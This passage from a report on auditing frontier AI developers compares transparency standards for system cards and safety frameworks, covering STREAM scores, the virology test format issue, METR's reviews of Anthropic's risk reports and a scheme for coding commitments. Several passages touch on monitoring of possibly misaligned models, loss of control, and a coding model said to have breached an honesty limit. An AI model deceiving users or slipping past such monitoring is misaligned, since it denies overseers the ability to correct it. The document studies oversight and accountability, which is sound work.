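| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts scored, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

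Each criterion has two levels, "minimum" and "full credit". For example, a card meets the minimum on one criterion if it says anything about how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, and earns full credit if it gives a rough figure, such as a number of days. On the criterion about ruling capabilities in or out, the minimum is a statement of whether a score on the test could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, the developer must also name the score ranges and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test.

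On each criterion, a card scores one point for meeting the full requirements, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and zero otherwise. Extra detail cannot make up for a gap in the minimum. A developer that explains at length how it selected a subset of questions, but never states how many questions the model answered, gets zero for that criterion. The half point makes the scoring less strict than the TRIPOD form's all-or-nothing rule, but McCaslin and colleagues do not regard it as a pass. They think a card that falls short of full marks on any criterion does not give outsiders enough information to scrutinise the tests independently.

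STREAM is stricter than TRIPOD about where information must appear, because it counts only what is in the system card. If a benchmark's original paper reports human scores but the developer leaves them out of its card, the card fails the criterion. The card is meant to show readers all the evidence in one place, and most will not look up a dozen technical papers to complete it, though the rule can seem harsh when the missing number is easy to find. Developers can leave out details that would be dangerous to publish if an independent body has seen them and the card includes that body's statement confirming this.

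The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests. A card can earn full marks even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as a competent reader could discover the flaws from the card. Readers should therefore not take a high STREAM score as a sign that a model is safe. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, the original TRIPOD statement, sets the same limit and warns against using its checklist to judge a study's quality or risk of bias. Scoring only the reporting keeps the scores fairly objective, because readers can agree that a card gives no margin of error without agreeing on how wide a margin would be acceptable.

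### What three system cards contained

In the autumn of 2025, three of STREAM's developers applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). They chose these three for being among the most detailed cards of that spring. Some other companies had published no card for their main model, or one with too little about biology and chemistry to score.

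For most of the tests, two analysts separately checked every criterion and recorded the passages they relied on. All three authors then reviewed each judgement together and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. Only one analyst made the first assessment of the Gemini card, for lack of time. The team then sent its findings to the three companies' safety teams and considered their objections before finalising the scores. This was a sensible precaution, because COMPare's team learned of its errors from critics after publication.

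Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria rather than 28 because no more than 23 of STREAM's criteria would normally apply to a single test. Some criteria are alternatives. A card needs one set of details if people graded the answers and another if a model did, and the required details also differ between tests with and without human baselines.

For each criterion, the team recorded the best performance on any test in any of the three cards. By this measure, the cards fully met eight criteria, partly met another eight, and did not meet the other seven at all. No card included an example question from a benchmark, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

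A hypothetical system card made from the best parts of three real ones scores 16 out of 23. The scores for individual tests were much lower, even when partial credit counts as a success.

| Card | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude 4 | Highest count for any test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
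| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest count for any test | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The imaginary card is still useful because a developer can dismiss an outsider's checklist as unrealistic, but it is harder to call a disclosure impractical when a direct competitor has already made it. Of the three real cards, only Gemini's included confidence intervals for its virology results, and only Gemini's left out the scores of human experts. Each company could have filled part of its gap by reporting what a rival reported, and in some cases by copying a number from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

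The seven criteria that nobody met may be too demanding. Reed and colleagues accept that practical constraints may explain some of the omissions. An example question could reveal something dangerous or leak into the training data of later models, and details of how testers elicit a model's abilities may be commercially valuable or help attackers. They suggest redacting the sensitive parts of the question and showing the elicitation details to an independent third party. They argue that even one redacted example from the private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" in Anthropic's card would help, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether the model was recalling facts or planning a procedure.

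These results come from three unusually detailed cards from early 2025, before STREAM existed. Several generations of models have followed, and the authors had the impression that cards were becoming more detailed over time. The scores are more useful for demonstrating the method than for describing what the companies publish now.

### One virology test, two answers

The most instructive case in the study is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. OpenAI's card lists a score of 59 per cent for o3, the same as its predecessor, o1. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

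OpenAI used a format in which the model picks a single correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a format in which the model must identify every correct answer. Given five options, someone who guesses will pick a single right answer one time in five, but will classify all five options correctly only one time in 32. When SecureBio ran both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

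| Model | Single correct answer | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

The easier format may have shown no gain because both models already got nearly everything it could measure right. The harder format left room for a difference and showed a nine-point gain. In this category, a developer must decide whether each new model has come close to a threshold, and the two results point to different conclusions.

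An adherence audit would have found nothing wrong here. OpenAI promised in its framework to evaluate capabilities in each risk category it tracks, and the card included such an evaluation. The relevant STREAM criterion requires developers to disclose and briefly justify any departure from a test's recommended method. OpenAI did this clearly for another benchmark, ProtocolQA, which it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

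OpenAI has a partial defence. SecureBio published its recommended method after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have flagged a departure from it. The card did state that the test used the single-answer format. OpenAI also used an early version of the test, which had a slightly different set of questions, so the drop from 59 to 44 per cent is not purely an effect of the format. But the card did not explain how the choice of format might affect the comparison between the two models.

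To show what human baselines would add to the Gemini card, Reed and colleagues redrew its chart with expert scores from other publications. On the new chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This is far more informative than Google DeepMind's chart, which compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. But the virology test caused a problem here too, because the experts had answered in the harder format and the model in the easier one. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch in a note under the chart, as their own standard requires.

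How refusals are counted still matters with newer models. In a later report on an unreleased model, SecureBio found that it beat every other system SecureBio had tested on the Virology Capabilities Test. On two related benchmarks, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better after SecureBio corrected for refusals. Both had refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 80 per cent of the others right, its raw score is 40 per cent, and a reader who does not know about the refusals will mistake a strong model with cautious safeguards for a weak one.

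### Who ran the tests, and whether the claims hold up

STREAM's criteria mostly cover the test itself, while Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, focus more on the circumstances around it. After surveying 25 papers on AI evaluation, they proposed that every report cover six features: who the evaluators were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They also wanted evaluators to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

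The team scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on each of these nine points, giving two for comprehensive reporting, one for minimal reporting and zero for none. The average was 0.86. Reports usually explained what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but the average was only 0.35 for access and resources. It was 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators, because three reports gave a little information about this and the other 17 gave none. This gap is serious if a developer is paying for the evaluation and wants a good result.

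Scores could vary as much among one company's reports as between companies. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, the highest in the sample. As with STREAM, the scores measure only disclosure, so a report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and justifying that decision.

Two studies presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 start from what developers wrote. In one, *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project. On a three-point scale, 38.1 per cent of the claims were well supported and 20.1 per cent were unsubstantiated. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3 per cent well supported and 28.1 per cent unsubstantiated.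 Most models on Hugging Face come from much smaller organisations than OpenAI or Anthropic, so these figures are not a reliable guide to the leading companies' system cards.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined documents closer to those cards, taking 61 claims from 16 publications by 12 model developers. Readers could directly verify only 21 per cent of the claims using the information released with them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions and lack of access to the materials. With so few claims, the true rate for such documents could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, even if the sample was representative.

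Checking whether a card's claims are supported would give a perfect score to a card with only three well-supported sentences about safety, because the developer decides how many claims to make. A checklist would take points off the same card for everything it left out. But a checklist may give credit for a confident statement with no support, the kind of statement Mahule and Chaudhury were looking for.

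Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) also call for a higher standard of evidence for safety claims. They argue that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible, and they want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require papers that make such claims to meet reproducibility standards.

### Choosing the one standard

Supporters of a common standard have not yet agreed on which one to use. Besides STREAM and Audit Cards, they can choose *EvalCards* (2025), which suggests that future versions might cover speed, computing cost and environmental impact. Governments have also begun to publish advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, belongs to a series with contributions from the EU's AI Office and government institutes in France and Singapore. It recommends that evaluators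 state the purpose of an evaluation and document its metrics, datasets and procedures. Most of these proposals overlap on these basics but differ on how much detail to require and which subjects to include.

The choice of weights can change which developer ranks first. The *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) divides a model's documentation into eight sections and gives 45 per cent of the total weight to two of them, safety evaluation and critical risk. Suppose one developer covers 90 per cent of those two sections and half of the other six, while a rival covers half of the two safety sections and 80 per cent of the rest. Under the Atlas's weights, the first developer wins by 68 points to 66.5. If all eight sections counted equally, the rival would win by 72.5 to 60. Giving safety more weight is reasonable, but it is a judgement, and a company that ranks badly will object to it.

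An auditor who uses a checklist has to defend every item on it. STREAM tried to make that easier by consulting the companies before publication and dropping criteria that reviewers considered too sensitive. It also asks mostly for facts that a developer should already have after running a careful test, and it found that many criteria took only a few sentences to meet. A company can still argue that it should not have to predict how its model's abilities will improve over the next three to six months, as one criterion requires, but it would have a harder time objecting to reporting how many questions a test contained.

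Publishing the score for each criterion, as Reed and colleagues did, makes the choice of weights much less contentious, because readers who think a criterion is unreasonable can ignore its score.

A single standard also makes it practical to score many models. The Atlas used language models to find and score the documentation of 50 models for less than three dollars in total. Reading 50 different frameworks and matching each one to its cards would cost far more. The Atlas reports that the leading developers, including xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, scored about 80 per cent, while most providers scored below 60 per cent. How far to trust a language model's scoring is a separate question, but the method would still be practical if human checks made it much more expensive.

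### Complete cards and broken promises

xAI's place near the top of the Atlas shows what a completeness score can miss. A checklist that awards points for reporting an honesty test would give xAI those points even for the coding model that, according to the Midas Project, breached the honesty limit in xAI's own framework.

A developer could also satisfy a common standard by leaving out a test it had promised. STREAM applies most of its criteria separately to each test in a card, so an omitted test is not scored. If a developer documents three tests well and one badly, it can raise its average by dropping the badly documented one. A checklist written for all developers cannot include the particular tests one of them promised to run.

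A partial solution would be to add a checklist item requiring each card to list every test in the developer's framework, with the result or a reason it is missing. That would catch most silent omissions. But a developer could still produce a complete card without following its framework, for example by writing that it had skipped two required tests for lack of time.

A more complete system card makes a broken promise easier to find. The Midas Project could make its case against xAI only because the honesty score was public. If a framework defines its threshold by how much a model helps novices, a reader needs to know how novices performed without the model to judge whether the developer applied the threshold correctly. A card that meets STREAM's criteria on baselines and interpretation would supply much of that evidence. An auditor could then use the framework to check the developer's conclusion,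 as well as confirm that the developer had published one.

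## The case that published documents cannot settle the question

Audits against a developer's own framework and audits against a shared checklist both rely on published text. Developers and advocates of inside access both doubt that such text can show whether a developer manages its models' dangers properly. If developers are right about how frameworks and cards work, the audits are too harsh, because they count as failures things that a company had good reason to leave open or leave out. Advocates of inside access object that a company can pass by publishing documents that agree with each other, which would make the audits too lenient.

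### The developers' case for discretion

Developers argue that nobody can write exact rules for judging a model years before it exists. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, which describes the task as preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". A test hard enough to be informative this year may be too easy next year. Developers therefore word many commitments loosely and leave the final decision to people who can weigh all the evidence at the time.

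Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had criticised Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer included unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and because the company had written a weaker compliance framework alongside it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

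A review that METR (2026) published in May gives developers some unintended support. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR thought the survey showed little because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. An auditor who scored only the document would have correctly found that Anthropic had not made its case, but could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion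 about the risk.

Developers can also point out that a system card is a summary. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, and a company may publish its full argument elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. An auditor who searches only the card will mark some published information as missing, though searching all of the company's public documents would solve that problem.

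Confidentiality is harder to overcome. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Some of this material still reaches governments under the EU's Code of Practice and SB 53, so regulators may know much more than the public can learn from a system card that reports little.

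These are good reasons to withhold a laboratory protocol or the details of a training run, but weaker reasons to withhold a conclusion, since a company can usually name the threshold a model has reached without helping an attacker or a competitor. The argument from flexibility is similarly limited, because a developer that cannot choose its tests in advance can still promise to record who made the final judgement and on what evidence. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks often leave unclear even who makes the final judgement.

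### How little the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve frameworks to measure how much they commit companies to do. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

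Under their benchmark, a company should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It should then choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears. For instance, a company might promise that if a model scores above 50 per cent on a test of virology skills, its filters will block 99 per cent of attempts to misuse those skills. If the filters cannot do that, the company should pause development or deployment until they can.

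Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The team also worked out what a company would score if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion, much as Reed and colleagues did for system cards.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score from matching the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
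| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Cohere's framework promises only about a twelfth of what the benchmark covers. In practice, the company may do exactly what it has promised, or more, or less. The scores measure which commitments a framework contains, not their quality or whether the company acts on them. They also involve subjective judgement, and the benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. The low percentages therefore depend partly on what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain.

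The quotations undermine adherence audits more than the percentages do, because they show that many of the promises are too vague to break. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. Several measure risk relative to their competitors, so if the whole industry became less careful, these companies could relax their standards without breaking a promise. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

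The companies can fairly reply that they did not write their early frameworks as compliance documents. Anthropic adopted the first one more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and a policy that a safety team is still revising as it learns will compare poorly with the rules for a nuclear plant. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and suggest that the frameworks make more sense as tools for improving a company's own practice than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account.

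But the field's youth explains only part of the gap. A company could score three times the median by copying commitments that at least one of its peers has made. The gap is widest in governance, where developers can borrow practices from older industries, yet the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. The reply has also been weaker since January 2026, because a developer that publishes a framework to satisfy SB 53 knows it is writing a compliance document.

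### When two texts agree

Advocates of inside access would still object if frameworks were stronger. Suppose a developer promises to switch off each new model's refusals and test whether it can help with biological weapons. The developer then reports in the system card that it ran the test and that the model fell short of the threshold. An adherence auditor would record the promise as kept after only comparing two statements by the same company. The testers might have used an earlier version of the model, left some refusals on, or run the test several times and reported the lowest score.

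Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders cannot verify developers' claims from public information, because it rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether the results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They want independent experts to check these claims using non-public material such as model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. These auditors would also judge the company's practices against its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can cause harm inside it without being released.

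Because some audits can establish much more than others, the proposal grades them on four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides, so the conclusions are mainly about that system. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and can reach conclusions about risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor would rely even less on those statements and would examine the full range of relevant systems and processes. An AAL-4 audit would also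 run continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company.

In the biological weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor might check the test records the company handed over. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the testers and read the minutes of the meeting where the company approved the release. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had staged the records.

Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it could make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. That would be a problem for a yearly audit such as the one Illinois requires. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or certify technology, including METR and UL Solutions, and these could gain from demand for audits. That doesn't make the argument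 wrong, but it is a reason to look at what reviewers have found when a company let them see more than it had published.

### What the withheld evidence changed

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

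Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples weakened one of the reasons for the verdict but did not overturn it. The remaining reasons affect whether the verdict will hold for the next model. If the risk is low because monitoring works well, the same monitoring may contain a more capable successor. But if the risk is low because the model cannot do much damage, that reassurance will not apply to a successor that can.

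Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. The reviewers did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. Their view of the monitoring changed because they read a fuller document. This is good evidence that the public version could not settle the question, but it also suggests that developers could settle more of it by publishing more, where that is safe.

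METR had much deeper access for its next review. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. It again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

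The public and private versions of the August report differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

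The public sentence was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. Nobody could have discovered either by comparing public documents. An auditor checking adherence would have noted only that the company had published its judgement.

### Who checks the evaluator

Evaluators with inside access cannot always publish the evidence they see. METR could freely share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling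 policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

Critics doubt that readers should rely on outside evaluators such as METR. Amodei promised in September to embed such evaluators in Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its regulator. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the job and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre as METR.

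Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate, but this rule does not cover friendships or shared offices. Brundage and colleagues propose further protections, including disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. METR's disagreements with Anthropic suggest that METR does not approve whatever it sees, but they give it no power to stay if Anthropic ends the arrangement.

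In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views, and it would be easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She also thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She would have outside investigators spend less effort checking those claims and more on producing new evidence. If she is right, inside access will not make a vague commitment checkable, because an auditor who can read every file in the company still needs to know what would count as breaking it.

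A company can also employ its own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. Listed companies and banks already have such teams, but seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit in Stelling and colleagues' study. Gomez and colleagues also report little evidence that anyone currently provides assurance about developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

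They divide audits into three levels. A model-level audit might examine whether dangerous-capability tests reflect a model's real behaviour. A system-level audit would cover matters such as the security of model weights, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit would look at who can approve or block a release. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest because people find new ways round the safeguards. Governance changes more slowly, so findings about it stay valid longer.

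A company could appoint an internal head of audit and bring in outside specialists. This would let it limit who sees the most sensitive material while gaining some independence. Internal auditors could check that staff had run every promised test before the company published its card, which no outside reader can do. However, they report to the board, and the public would learn their findings only if the company published them.

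### What documents can settle

The best defence of document audits starts with how little time they take. COMPare's researchers needed at most seven hours for each trial, whereas METR had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks and covered one question. Anyone can repeat a document audit from the same texts and dispute particular entries. Document audits also need nobody's permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot with four participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, while a reader can check all twelve companies with published frameworks whether or not they cooperate.

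Published documents are also the right evidence for reporting commitments. If a developer promised without exceptions to publish a result and did not publish it anywhere, its private files might show that it ran the test or had a good reason for not publishing, but they cannot show that it kept the promise. An auditor should therefore search everything the developer has published before recording a breach, and read any exception for confidentiality as part of the promise.

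When a commitment concerns practice, such as running a test or securing model weights, a statement in the system card that the developer kept it is only the company's word. An auditor can mark such a commitment "reported as done" rather than "fulfilled" and leave it out of any percentage that readers might take as proof of what happened inside the company.

A document audit produces a list of what a company's policies require. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test a company's practices against its own stated policies, so their auditors would need such a list anyway. The company can contest the list's wording before anyone asks to see its files. Someone with inside access could then start with the commitments for which the only evidence is the company's word, particularly where the system card gives too little detail to judge the result.

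## What a framework commits its author to report

Before an auditor can count the promises a developer kept, someone has to turn a framework of twenty pages or more into a list of commitments that can be checked one by one. Much of the disagreement about adherence starts at this step. In February and September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. Both times, the two sides mostly agreed about what was in the system card but disagreed about what the framework had required.

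A coding scheme is a set of written rules for making this list and for sorting the card's contents into categories that an auditor can count. The auditor should write the rules before opening the card, because an auditor who knows that the company missed a promise may be tempted to read that promise more strictly.

### Splitting the text into single commitments

Each entry on the list should bind the developer to one practice, but framework sentences often bind it to several. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) examines a passage from section 5.2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that contains five commitments. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to release the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category it tracks, its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and any other context that was decisive. If the model is beyond a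 High threshold, OpenAI also promises to release information about the safeguards.

The score can depend on how finely the auditor splits such a passage. Suppose a card includes three of the first four items and the condition for the fifth does not arise. An auditor who treats the passage as one commitment will mark it partly fulfilled, which counts as a failure under strict scoring and a success under lenient scoring. An auditor who scores each item separately will record three successes and one failure, or 75 per cent under either method.

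A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever a card could report one part without the other. The drawback is that a developer that spells out its promise in a long list gets more entries than one that makes the same promise in a phrase. But keeping the sentence whole hides which part is missing, as the all-or-nothing items in the TRIPOD form do for medical papers.

### What to record about each commitment

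The auditor then labels each commitment "must", "will" or "may" to record how strongly it binds the developer. "Must" covers any wording that leaves the developer no choice, including a prohibition. "Will" covers a stated intention, and "may" covers a permission. It is safer to record qualifiers separately, because they can weaken a firm verb, as in "will update its report as appropriate".

Companies also write much of their frameworks in the present tense, describing what they do. "We publish our results" could be a promise or a report of current practice. If the company does not publish its results, it has either broken a promise or misdescribed what it does. SB 53 makes large developers' frameworks binding, so it is reasonable to code such a sentence as if it said "will".

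If a framework says its developer "may consult outside experts", the developer can consult none and still act consistently with it. Because permissions can't be broken, they belong on a separate list and not in the adherence rate, like promises too vague to test.

The next three entries are the trigger, the subject and the place. The trigger is the condition that brings the commitment into force, such as the launch of a model above a certain threshold. The subject is the result, judgement or fact that the developer promised to report. The place is where the developer promised to report it, which could be the system card, a separate report, a changelog or a letter to a regulator. A promise to notify a regulator is a real commitment, but the developer would fulfil it outside the system card.

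Finally, the auditor separates duties to do something, such as testing a model for cyber abilities, from duties to publish something, such as the test score. Duties to publish are called reporting commitments. Often, a promise to run an assessment is in one chapter and a general promise to publish the results of assessments is in another. The auditor has to decide whether the two together amount to a promise to publish that particular result. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra depends largely on this decision.

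### Coding the card

With the list complete, the auditor looks for each reporting commitment in the system card and gives it one of five codes.

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reported | The developer published everything it promised, in a place the commitment allows |
| Partly reported | The developer published some of it, or an equivalent that readers have to translate |
| Absent | The auditor searched every place the commitment allows and found nothing |
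| Contradicted | The developer's own text shows that it did something else |
| Not applicable | The trigger was not met |

Beside each code, the auditor quotes the framework and the card. If an item is absent, the auditor replaces the card quotation with a list of the documents searched and the search terms used. If a developer writes that it skipped a promised test, the auditor codes the item as "contradicted" and notes that the developer declared the departure.

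Samadi has sensible rules for the awkward cases. Samadi drops an item from the denominator as irrelevant only if the document's stated scope excludes it. An item the developer did not report gets little or no credit, even if the company may have done the work internally. A redacted item can earn partial credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why.

If the framework itself allows redaction, as section 5.2 does where necessary to protect safety or intellectual property, an adherence audit should code a redaction within that exception as "reported", with a note.

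Samadi's own scores measure how well a public document supports a safety claim, from 0 to 4 in each of eight weighted categories. The disclosure promise in section 5.2 gets 3 out of 4 for its scope, because OpenAI partly decides internally which deployments are "major". That score reflects the quality of the promise and would be the same whether or not OpenAI had ever kept it. But it is useful for an auditor to know that the company has some control over what triggers disclosure.

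### Two rates and one denominator

Let R be the number of applicable reporting commitments coded as reported, P the number partly reported, A the number absent and C the number contradicted. Then

strict rate = R ÷ (R + P + A + C)

lenient rate = (R + P) ÷ (R + P + A + C).

Suppose an auditor finds 40 commitments in a framework, of which 24 are reporting commitments that apply to the model. The other 16 either require something other than reporting or do not apply. The system card reports 12 of the 24 in full, reports 6 in part and omits 6. The strict rate counts only full reports and is 12/24, or 50 per cent. The lenient rate also counts partial reports and is 18/24, or 75 per cent.

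An auditor who mistakenly divided by all 40 commitments would get 30 and 45 per cent. That would penalise the company for not reporting things it never promised to report, such as the encryption of its model weights, and the company could raise both figures by deleting its chapter on security. An auditor who made the opposite mistake and counted the other 16 commitments as kept would get 70 and 85 per cent. The strict rate for one card therefore runs from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on how the auditor treats commitments that should not be in the calculation.

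The gap between the strict and lenient rates is P divided by the denominator, here 25 percentage points. It shows how much of the result depends on the auditor's view of partly kept promises. When the gap is wide, readers should look at the partly reported items before quoting either rate.

It helps to give separate rates for firm and qualified commitments. For example, 10 of the 24 commitments might be firm, while the other 14 contain phrases such as "as appropriate".

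| | Reported | Partly | Absent | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified (10) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Qualified (14) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 29% | 64% |
| All (24) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 75% |

This company mostly does what it firmly promised and often uses the exceptions it allows itself. A reader who saw only the overall figure of 50 per cent might conclude that it breaks half its promises, which is a much more serious criticism.

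### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is a good test of the scheme because OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements. In the introduction, OpenAI identifies it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. It covers four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN); harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

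Here are seven of its commitments, coded as above.

| Commitment | Strength | Do or publish | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, unless further measures reduce it enough | "Must" in effect | Do | None |
| Estimate risks using tiers | Present tense, qualified | Do | None |
| Write down why the remaining risk is acceptable | Present tense | Do | None |
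| Document the results of each covered model's assessment | Present tense | Do, and publish where the law requires it | Model Report |
| Publish details of the assessments at launch | Present tense | Publish | System card or elsewhere |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | "Will" | Publish | Changelog |
| Ask outside experts for input | "May" | Do | None |

OpenAI never uses the words "must" or "shall" in the document. The first commitment in the table comes closest, but even that depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable.

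Only one sentence in OpenAI's framework expressly commits the company to publish anything about a particular model. In it, OpenAI promises details of the risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. An auditor who has read only the card therefore cannot mark a result as absent. The sentence also sets no minimum amount of detail, so a paragraph might be enough.

The commitment to document results in a Model Report could be stronger. OpenAI notes that the Model Report is the transparency report that SB 53 requires. A system card can serve as this report, so a reader who finds no separate report would reasonably expect the results in the card.

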